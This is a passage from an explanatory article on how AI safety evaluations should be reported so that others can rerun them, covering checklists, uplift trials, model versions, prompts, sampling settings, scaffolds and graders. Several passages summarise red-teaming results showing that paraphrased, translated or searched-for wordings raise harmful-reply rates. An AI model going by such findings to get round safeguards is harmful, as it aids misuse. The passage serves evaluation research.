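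Other parts of the checklist suit safety evaluations better than readers might expect from their titles. Authors who use several models have to fill in the relevant sections separately for each, so a model that grades replies gets its own entries. The template's notes on prompts also cover tuning. Authors should report whether they changed a prompt after seeing interim outputs, as the team in the earlier tuning example did.

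Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the process. The experts who voted are also the paper's authors, and the team had offered them co-authorship for taking part. They voted on the core team's list and added nothing to it, so an item the core team hadn't thought of was unlikely to get in. Of the 80 panellists, 68 were in North America or Europe. The team designed the checklist mainly for text-only models. For agents, where exact prompts can be impractical to report, the team accepts source code, configuration files or a structured description.

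Anyone scoring papers against *GUIDE-LLM* must also decide what a blank means. The paper allows authors to leave an inapplicable item blank, but the template calls for "N/A". The template's rule is better for scoring because it avoids the ambiguity that the CONSORT raters faced.

Marks and Vollberg attached a completed *GUIDE-LLM* checklist to their study, but a checklist can't supply information the researchers don't have. They requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, though some of the models accept only a fixed value, and the service they used to access the models doesn't report the temperature it applied. They could therefore report only the temperature they requested and acknowledge that they didn't know what was applied.

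### Checklists from medicine and software engineering

Medical researchers have written several checklists for language models. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, radiology researchers explain that older checklists for medical AI don't fit these models well. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, and its training data is so large that the test data may not be independent of it. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short list of minimum items for medical studies of a model's accuracy, covers both problems.

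TRIPOD-LLM is much longer, with 19 items and 50 subitems. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing checklist for models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. Of the subitems, 32 apply to every study and the rest depend on its design and task. Many subitems concern patients and clinical care, and a safety evaluation could ignore them. One that would carry over well requires the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training data and in the test data. If all the test items are newer than the training data, the model can't have trained on them. Outside researchers often won't know the training dates, and Gallifant and colleagues want them to state when this information is not available.

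CHART, the checklist by Huo and colleagues, covers studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice. It has 12 items with 39 subitems, and 531 people took part in both rounds of its Delphi survey. It requires authors to report how they developed their prompts, when and where they queried the chatbot, and what they counted as a correct answer. The last requirement also applies to refusal tests, which need to define what counts as a refusal.

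The software engineering checklist is the most useful of these for tests of agents. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) models it on CONSORT and divides its items into requirements and recommendations. For agents, the items include the tools the model could use and a full record of each tool call, with its inputs, result and place in the sequence. The main checklist also includes data leakage, repeated runs and the spread of results across those runs.

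Many of the items have a tag, such as "agents" or "benchmarking", and apply only to studies of that kind, so raters would have less to decide for themselves than in the two CONSORT reviews. Some of the other items are awkward to score because they concern study design rather than reporting. One recommends including a model with downloadable weights as a baseline whenever a study uses commercial models. Such a baseline makes a later rerun easier, but a study without one may still be well reported.

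### Evaluations with human participants

Some safety evaluations have human participants, and the older checklists apply directly to these. In an uplift trial, people attempt a difficult task, such as completing a biological protocol, with or without help from an AI model. The difference between the groups shows how much the model would help someone who wanted to do harm. McCaslin and colleagues point researchers to CONSORT for reporting the results, to its sister guideline SPIRIT for the trial protocol, and to public registries for registering the plan.

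When the participants are people, the checklist items that were dropped for models apply again. Readers need to know how the researchers assigned people to groups, how many dropped out of each, and whether participants gave consent, particularly if they handled materials in a laboratory. Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, but the people grading their work can be blinded to it.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies and added some provisional recommendations for chemical and biological tasks, several of which concern the participants. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use stand-ins, and a report that calls these stand-ins "novices" should give their education, their background in chemistry or biology and their experience with AI. Some organisations recruit their own employees or people with security clearances, who may have more technical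 skill than the attackers they represent.

Keeping the control group untreated is harder than in a drug trial, because its members can get the treatment at home. They might use a commercial chatbot after hours, and search engines now show AI answers to people who didn't ask for them. AI help in the control group makes the measured uplift too small, so the model looks safer than it is. Some researchers try to limit the control group to the online resources of 2023. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe the measures against this contamination, such as monitored devices, and notable cases in which it happened anyway.

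If only the AI group gets a lesson in using chatbots, the lesson may also teach them some biology, which would exaggerate the uplift. Giving both groups the lesson would avoid much of this. Without any lesson, people often use the model less than the researchers expected, and the trial then underestimates what a practised user could do. The report should say whether participants were trained, and how.

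Uplift trials are also expensive and slow, so many are small. With 20 people in each group, a trial would usually miss a real increase in the success rate from 20% to 40%. A report of "no significant uplift" has to state what size of effect the trial could have detected, or readers may mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of safety.

An uplift trial needs the items for models as well, because the model is the treatment. A paper could fully describe its participants and randomisation but report only that one group "had access to an AI assistant". McCaslin and colleagues recommend stating which models the group could use, whether their safeguards were on, and what extra tools came with them. That list should also include the exact version and system prompt, which *GUIDE-LLM* requires.

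The other common case is the human baseline, where people take the same test as the model so that readers can compare the scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite a complaint by Wei and colleagues (2025) that model reports sometimes claim a score "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. On a virology test, the average for undergraduates is a very different standard from the average for working virologists.

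The reporting template by McCaslin and colleagues has fields for the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications and years of experience, and how the team recruited them. Other fields cover the time they had, the tools they could use, any payment for good performance, and whether they took the whole test or only part of it. These conditions affect the comparison as much as the choice of people does. If experts had one hour and no internet access, while the model could search the web and the team kept the best of its ten attempts, the two scores don't measure the same thing. A team without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

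## Model version, prompts and sampling settings

A report can mention the model version, prompts and sampling settings but describe them too vaguely for anyone to rerun the evaluation, as in these invented examples.

| Detail | Full report | Vague report | What can go wrong in a rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | gpt-4o-2024-11-20, queried 3–5 March 2025 | "GPT-4o" | The second team tests a different model |
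| Access | Developer's programming interface, no web search | "ChatGPT" | The website adds its own instructions and filters |
| Safeguards | Public version, all filters on | Nothing | The two teams test versions that refuse at different rates |
| Prompts | Full text, with any examples in order | "We asked the model to help with each task" | The second team has to guess the wording |
| Revisions | Four drafts, tried on 50 other requests | "After some prompt tuning" | Nobody can tell whether the score is the best of many |
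| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, limit of 1,024 tokens | "Default settings" | Defaults differ between models and change over time |
| Runs | Five per request, averaged | "Averaged over several runs" | Nobody knows how far the two scores should differ |

### Which model answered

Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT" can refer to several underlying models. Similarly, "Llama" can refer to a model with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. The access route also matters because a chatbot's website and the developer's programming interface (API) can give the same model different system prompts, safety filters and memory.

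Some model names that look precise don't always refer to the same model. Google says its "stable" Gemini models "usually don't change", but it points any name ending in "latest" to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. In 2026, gemini-flash-latest referred to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from 21 January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from 19 May. A report that uses such a name also needs to state which model the name referred to on the day of the test.

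A developer that withdraws a model can also reassign its name to a new one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later. Since then, the Gemini API has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. A team that reran a September evaluation now would get a score for the wrong model, even if the original report was accurate, and might not notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a 1 December announcement of automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon, which was seven weeks old at the time. Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, typically returns an error for a retired model instead, which is much better for a rerun because the second team at least knows that the model is gone.

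Requests to other developers' retired models also return errors. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in the model's identifier. Amazon Bedrock and some other platforms set their own dates, so a model may remain available there for longer. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that previews may get only two weeks. It will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and, after three months' notice, the GPT-4o version in the table above on 14 January 2027. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but most outside teams have roughly one to two years to rerun a test of these models.

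A developer can bring back a retired model only if it has kept the weights, the numbers that training produced. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. It said it retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number, and acknowledged that retiring them restricts research. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitments a step beyond anything he had seen at other labs, and OpenAI's deprecations page contains no similar promise. Stored weights would let Anthropic repeat its own tests,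 but they don't help outside teams until Anthropic makes the old models available again, which so far it only hopes to do.

Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but a team rerunning the evaluation still has to run the model correctly. The International Network warns that software bugs, quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) or a misconfigured chat template can degrade a model in ways that are hard to spot in the total score. A full report therefore specifies the serving software and the precision of the weights.

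The same model version may also exist with and without safeguards. When a test asks whether a model can explain how to make a weapon, refusals hide what the model knows, so a developer may test a variant trained not to refuse. If the report doesn't mention the variant, a second team using the public model will probably get a lower score and may conclude that the original result was wrong. The International Network asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on, why, and how they got round them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a "cyber permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, available only to approved customers for defensive security work. If a report on hacking ability names only "Gemini 4 Argon", readers can't tell which version was tested.

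### Prompts

A full report includes the system prompt, the template around each test item, and any worked examples in the order the model saw them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. The prompt text has to be in the report or its public files. OpenAI scheduled its service for stored prompts to close on 30 November 2026, so a report that gave only a stored prompt's ID would be of little use now.

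Researchers have known for some years that prompt formatting alone can change scores on capability tests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cites a spread of up to 76 percentage points for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5's largest spread across 53 tasks was 56 points, but its median spread was 6.4. The survey treats the effect on safety scores as a concern yet to be tested.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested whether five models responded differently when 370 harmful requests were reworded or translated. They sent each request in its original English, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of English and Chinese, and as an indirect or hypothetical question. A model from a developer whose models were not being tested judged every reply. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained usable harmful help.

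| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Lowest of the five forms | Highest of the five forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 20.0 |

The paraphrase most closely matches a rerun in which the second team has to guess the wording, and it changed the score by 0.3 to 5.1 points. Most of the larger changes in the table made the models look safer. The totals don't show that, depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe reply in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other form. Three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese machine translation, so other kinds of rewording might have larger or smaller effects.

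Searching for the worst wording produces much larger changes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports how many of 100 requests drew at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the most harmful paraphrase of each request. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 17% to 64%. These results are useful for estimating what a persistent attacker could achieve, but they overstate how much an honest guess at a missing prompt would change a score.

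Question format also affects scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. In the open-ended version, scores were 19.6 points better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and 4.8 points better on a test of social bias. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open-ended ones. The wording of a grader's instructions can also change results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rephrasing those instructions alone moved one model's harmful-response rate by 20 points.

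The International Network says evaluators who revise their prompts should record what they changed, why, and how the score changed. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The report then has to identify the items used for the final score. Otherwise, if one team calculated its score from 40 of its 200 requests, a second team might run all 200 and compare results from two different tests.

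### Temperature and other sampling settings

A language model writes one token at a time. For each possible next token *i* it computes a score, zᵢ, and the temperature T determines how these scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin only with "Sorry", which has a score of 2, or "Sure", which has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "Sure" is 1/(e² + 1), or 11.9%. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 0, and the probability falls to 1/(e⁴ + 1), or 1.8%. Over 200 requests like this one, about 24 replies would begin with "Sure" at the higher temperature and about 4 at the lower. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score.

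Two related settings, top-p and top-k, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In the example at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.85 would remove "Sure", since "Sorry" already has 88.1%. A report that gives the temperature but not top-p can therefore mislead readers.

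In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how temperature affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label varied between seeds rose from 5.1% at a temperature of zero to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. But the overall rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, which Larsen suggests may be because replies became less coherent. A rerun at a different temperature could therefore produce a similar overall compliance rate but different labels for many prompts.

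Token limits affect safety scores because a grader sees only the part of a reply that fits within the limit. Zhou and colleagues cut replies off at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. A model that begins with a long warning and then gives harmful instructions might pass at that limit but fail at 2,000 tokens.

Reasoning effort can matter even more. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) includes a baseline test with plain harmful requests, in which turning on reasoning lowered the share of safe replies from 99.8% to 75.0% for Pangu-Embedded-7B, but only from 99.0% to 97.3% for Qwen3-8B. If a report omits the reasoning setting, readers can't tell whether it affected the results a lot or a little.

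Developers are removing temperature as a setting. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that GPT-5 doesn't let users choose it. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is off. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in July 2026, and Anthropic removed all three from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's API still accept them for older models, so a rerun may also need the API version. For newer models, a full report states that the temperature could not be set, which is more informative than "default settings" because that phrase might mean the team never checked.

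### Why a temperature of zero still gives varying output

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when it always takes the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, attributes most of this variation to other people's requests to the same server.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches to save time, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one scores higher, and all the text after that token may then differ.

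Horace He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When he rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slowed a speed test with a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. A team running a downloaded model can choose to make this change, but the user of a company's API can't.

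A model's responses to the same request can differ in wording but receive the same safety label. Zhou and colleagues sent their original requests five times each to two models at a temperature of zero. For DeepSeek-V3, 98% of the repeats differed in wording, but no safety label changed for either model. Larsen, also using a temperature of zero, found that labels changed on 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen's test had a separate label for partial help and included 112 requests about copyright, which were by far the least stable. Zhou and colleagues used only requests about violence, physical harm, fraud and cyber abuse. Some of Larsen's label changes also came from the grader rather than the model.

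### How many runs, and when a rerun agrees

Since some variation is unavoidable, a second team has to know how much to expect. If an evaluation has *n* items and the team runs each one *k* times, the variance of the average score is

(between-item variance + within-item variance / k) / n

The between-item variance measures how much the chance of a refusal differs between requests, and the within-item variance measures how much the answers to the same request vary. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in the score, is the square root of the whole expression.

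If a model refuses 90% of 200 requests, with a between-item variance of 0.04 and a within-item variance of 0.05, then one run per request gives the estimated refusal rate a variance of 0.09/200, or a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Five runs per request reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, and further runs cannot reduce it below 1.4. Running 400 different requests once each would give 1.5 points, with fewer than half as many replies as running 200 requests five times.

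These standard errors are too large for judging a rerun, because a rerun uses the same requests. Any unusually easy or hard requests affect both scores equally, so the between-item variance cancels. That leaves a standard error of 1.6 points for one run per request and 0.7 for five. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, and 95% of differences should be no larger than 1.96 times that standard error.

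| Second test | One run per request in both tests | Five runs per request in both tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun with the same 200 requests | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Replication with 200 new requests | 5.9 points | 4.4 points |

Suppose the first team reports 90% and the second gets 86.5%. This gap of 3.5 points is unremarkable with one run per request, but with five runs it suggests that the model or some setting has changed. A reader who applied the usual published standard error of 2.1 points to a rerun would allow a gap of 5.9 points and miss real changes.

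If the first team ran each request only once, the second team can't remove the random error in the original score, however many times it repeats the test, and gaps of up to 3.1 points could still be due to chance. The second team also needs to know the variance between runs of the same request. It can estimate this from its own repeated runs, but it would do better to check the estimate against the original runs. The most useful thing to publish is therefore the number of refusals for each request, along with the number of runs. This also lets the second team see whether the same requests failed, which is a much more sensitive check than comparing totals.

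A matching total score is only weak evidence that the second team used the right settings. Four of the five paraphrase effects that Zhou and colleagues measured were smaller than 2 points, so a team could guess the wrong wording and still appear to have reproduced the score, even with five runs per request.

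## Scaffolds, graders and test items

A refusal test may call the model only once per request, but a test of hacking ability can call it hundreds of times, and the scaffold controls what the model sees before each call. To rerun a test that gives an agent an hour to break into a practice server, a second team needs the scaffold's code and its commit, which identifies the exact version. It also needs the list of tools and the environment image, a snapshot of the files and software on the machines involved, because a newer image might lack the flaw that the agent exploited. Finally, it needs the limits on steps, time and cost, because an agent that fails after 50 steps might succeed after 200.

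Retry rules are easy to leave out. "We retried failed runs" could mean restarting runs after a server crash, which changes the results little, or restarting them after the agent failed, which gives the agent another attempt. If an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, allowing up to three attempts raises its success rate to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

### How much a scaffold changes a safety score

In the main experiment of Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding*, six models, in their February 2026 versions, answered 2,617 items from tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. They answered each item directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model works in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. The second adds a critic, which is the same model with different instructions, and lets the model revise its answer once. In the third, map-reduce, the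 model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results. The analysis covers 60,112 responses.

| Scaffold | Safe responses | Change from direct, in points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Models varied widely around these averages. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

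Much of the map-reduce effect seems to occur because the implementation usually left the answer options out of the sub-questions, even though most items were multiple-choice. Of the 423 prompts containing sub-questions that Gringras logged, only 8 showed any sign of the options. Putting the options back for 200 items recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of five models, but none of it for Llama 4.

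The popular toolkit LangChain has its own version of map-reduce, in which the model still sees the original question when it answers each part. On the same 50 bias questions, with the same DeepSeek model, LangChain's version lowered the score by 4 points and Gringras's lowered it by 28. The sample is small, but the gap is big, and a report could describe either version as "a map-reduce scaffold".

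The prompts inside a scaffold also affect scores. In another experiment, three versions of a scaffold made the same four calls and differed only in how strictly they told the model to check for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias test by less than 4 points for every model. The strictest lowered it by 2.3 to 22.0 points, largely because models began answering "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer.

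Gringras used simple scaffolds and didn't test dangerous capabilities. Most of the items also needed no tools or memory, so the small effects of ReAct and the critic may not carry over to long agent tasks.

### One model, two harnesses

Scaffolds have made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a capability test in which an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes two harnesses (another word for scaffolds). With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

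In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. ARC Prize published scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
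| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by 24 points with the standard harness and by almost nothing with the adapter. A second team that knew the effort but not the harness could miss the original score by 60 points. A $20,000 cost limit would have cut short only the standard runs, because each of those in the table cost over $26,000 and each adapter run cost under $20,000.

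OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gap for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

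OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument that the adapted setup is closer to how people use the model is reasonable. ARC argues that a generic harness makes comparisons between models fairer and exposes their weaknesses. The two setups measure different things, so either is acceptable if the report names the one used.

Readers misinterpreted scores when the harness name was omitted. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. ARC Prize's summary table lists both results in one column without harness labels.

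### Changing only the grader

A report should give the grader model's version, prompt and settings, as well as the number of judgements per reply, the rule for combining them, and how well the model agrees with human graders.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* varied only the grading prompt. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the saved replies under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%. The models' ranking also changed. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

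Most of this change came from copyright requests, where the rate moved by 39.6 points. In every other category, including chemical and biological weapons, it moved by 5.4 points or less. Grading prompts may therefore matter less for the most dangerous requests, at least with this grader. The study had no human labels, so its results don't show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate.

Gringras scored 11,622 replies to the refusal test twice, once with a keyword program and once with Gemini 3 Flash. The two sets of scores agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. For DeepSeek's model, one scaffold effect was a drop of 14.2 points when scored by the keyword program and a rise of 3.6 points when scored by Gemini.

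*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements of 236 replies and used them to check several graders. Three models using the same general prompt matched the human labels on 80.5%, 85.2% and 87.3% of replies. The same models matched on 89.4% to 95.3% when each request had its own list of harms and exemptions. Another grader, Qwen3Guard, has a middle category called "controversial". It matched the human labels on 87.3% of replies when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 80.9% when it counted as safe, so a second team would need to know how that category was counted as well as which grader was used.

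### Working back from a grader's errors

Suppose the model really gives harmful help on 10% of requests in the 200-request evaluation, so 20 replies are harmful and 180 are safe. Two graders score the same replies.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of harmful replies it misses | 5% | 30% |
| Share of safe replies it flags | 10% | 1% |
| Harmful replies flagged | 19 | 14 |
| Safe replies flagged, on average | 18 | 1.8 |
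| Reported harm rate | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| Share of judgements that are correct | 90.5% | 96.1% |

One grader nearly doubles the true rate and the other understates it by a fifth. The bottom row would not warn a reader of this. Grader A's 90.5% sounds respectable, but a grader that called every reply safe would be right 90% of the time and report no harm at all. Reports therefore need both error rates as well as overall agreement. With both, a reader can estimate the true rate:

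true rate = (reported rate − share of safe replies flagged) / (1 − share of harmful replies missed − share of safe replies flagged)

For grader A, this gives (0.185 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.10. The correction is especially useful for a rerun, because developers retire grader models too. A second team that has to use a different grader can compare the corrected scores, though not the raw ones, if somebody has measured both graders against human graders on similar replies.

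Real error rates can be much higher than these. The grader in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a combination of several automatic judges, missed 16.4% of harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, the grader in the example would report a harm rate of 42.5%. The MLCommons grader was judging replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get round a model's safeguards. Such replies are harder to judge than replies to plain requests. Its developers also chose to accept more false alarms so that it would miss few harmful replies. They warn against treating the absolute rates as precise but consider the grader stable enough to compare models.

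That comparison works only if the grader makes similar errors on every model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that two equally safe systems will generally get different scores when the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose a second model also gives harmful help on 10% of requests but writes its safe replies in a style that grader A flags as harmful 20% of the time. Its reported harm rate would be 27.5%, against 18.5% for the first model.

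False alarms also matter when an attacker or red team keeps trying until the grader reports a success. Of the 37 replies that grader A flags, 18 are safe, so only about half of its reported successes are real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected the results of published attack methods for such errors and found many of the methods far less effective than they had seemed.

If a grader were wrong 10% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of three judgements per reply would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Extra judgements help less than this in practice, because a model that misreads a reply once will often misread it again, and different models can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that close agreement among a panel of graders was a poor guide to whether they were correct. Gringras had Claude Opus 4.6 check a sample of Gemini's judgements, and the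 two agreed on 94.7% of them, which is reassuring but doesn't replace a check by people.

### Which items, and in what format

Naming a public benchmark doesn't always identify the test items, because the team may have used a subset or an early version, or dropped some items afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness, while its official result was 7.8%. A team that uses a subset should publish the item identifiers, or the selection rule and random seed.

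A report should state how many records it excluded and why. Gringras removed 2,696 of 62,808 records and accounts for all of them: 625 empty replies, 5 that the grader couldn't score, 2,000 from the wrong model and 66 with the wrong prompt. Multiple-choice replies that the program couldn't read stayed in and counted as unsafe, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score under map-reduce from 74.0% to 69.8%.

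Answer format can completely hide a difference between two models. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the research organisation SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI's April 2025 model report for o3 used a version with a single correct answer to each question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). A reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at this kind of work.

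SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no others. In SecureBio's tests with this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its limit, though a limit of 59% would be surprisingly low unless many of the questions were ambiguous. Another possibility is that the harder format magnifies small differences between models. If each question had five statements and a model judged each one independently, a model that judged 81% of statements correctly would get 35% of questions fully right, while one that judged 85% correctly would get 44%. A single-answer test could easily miss that four-point difference in accuracy on individual statements.

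The two results differ in more than format. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions, and SecureBio ran the later tests itself, so the four scores don't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI stated that it had used the single-answer version. It could not have warned readers that this departed from SecureBio's recommended format, which SecureBio had not yet published, but the same omission would be harder to excuse now.

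Test format also affects comparisons between models and people. The human experts took the harder version of the virology test, so their score can't fairly be compared with that of a model that took the single-answer version. Reed and colleagues show these two scores side by side in a chart of results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but disclose the mismatch in the caption.

Changing the question format can also reverse the order of two models. In Gringras's comparison of 70 sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice questions (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus outperformed GPT-5.2 on open-ended ones (75.0% to 60.0%). The change of grader may again explain part of this reversal.

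### Code and logs

Prose is a poor way to convey this much detail. Li and colleagues' grading lists for 3,489 requests average 4,060 characters each. The total, about 14 million characters, is too much to print in a model report but fits easily in a file. Shared code also includes settings that its authors never thought to mention, such as how many times the scaffold retries a failed call and how the grader handles an empty reply.

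Run logs record what happened, which can differ from what the team's code requested. Gringras planned a 2,048-token limit for the scaffolded runs, but a configuration error set it to 1,024. The 2,000 records from the wrong model were Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. A methods section written from the plan would have been wrong on both points. Comparing raw replies with their scores also exposed a bug in an answer-parsing program that had created a false 48-point gap on a test of factual recall.

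Logs can also reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. Gemini 3 Pro gave unreadable multiple-choice answers 3.0% of the time through the reseller OpenRouter and 0.6% through either of Google's own services. A second team with only the average could not have traced the difference to the access route.

Even good logs have gaps. Gringras's records of the second grader's judgements did not store the identifier of each call, so 905 judgements could each have come from more than one logged request. Code can also be ambiguous. The study's list of models includes mistral-large-latest, a name that does not specify a version. A few sentences of prose can cover what neither code nor logs explain, which includes why a team chose these items, how many earlier versions it discarded, and whether anyone compared the grader with people.

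Hosted features are harder to record because they run on the provider's servers. In OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 setup, the script sends the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers restore the model's private reasoning. The script shows that this feature was on, but it doesn't contain the reasoning or the software that summarises long histories. OpenAI can change that software while the script stays the same. The same goes for a web search tool that a provider runs. A report should at least name each hosted feature and give the dates of use.

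Live websites raise a similar problem, because pages may change or disappear before a rerun, or somebody may post the answers to the test. Saving every page the agent opened lets others check the original run, but the agent may try to open other pages in a rerun. A team can avoid this by giving the agent a fixed collection of pages from the start, although the team is then testing an agent that can't use the live web.

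## Turning a written report into a score

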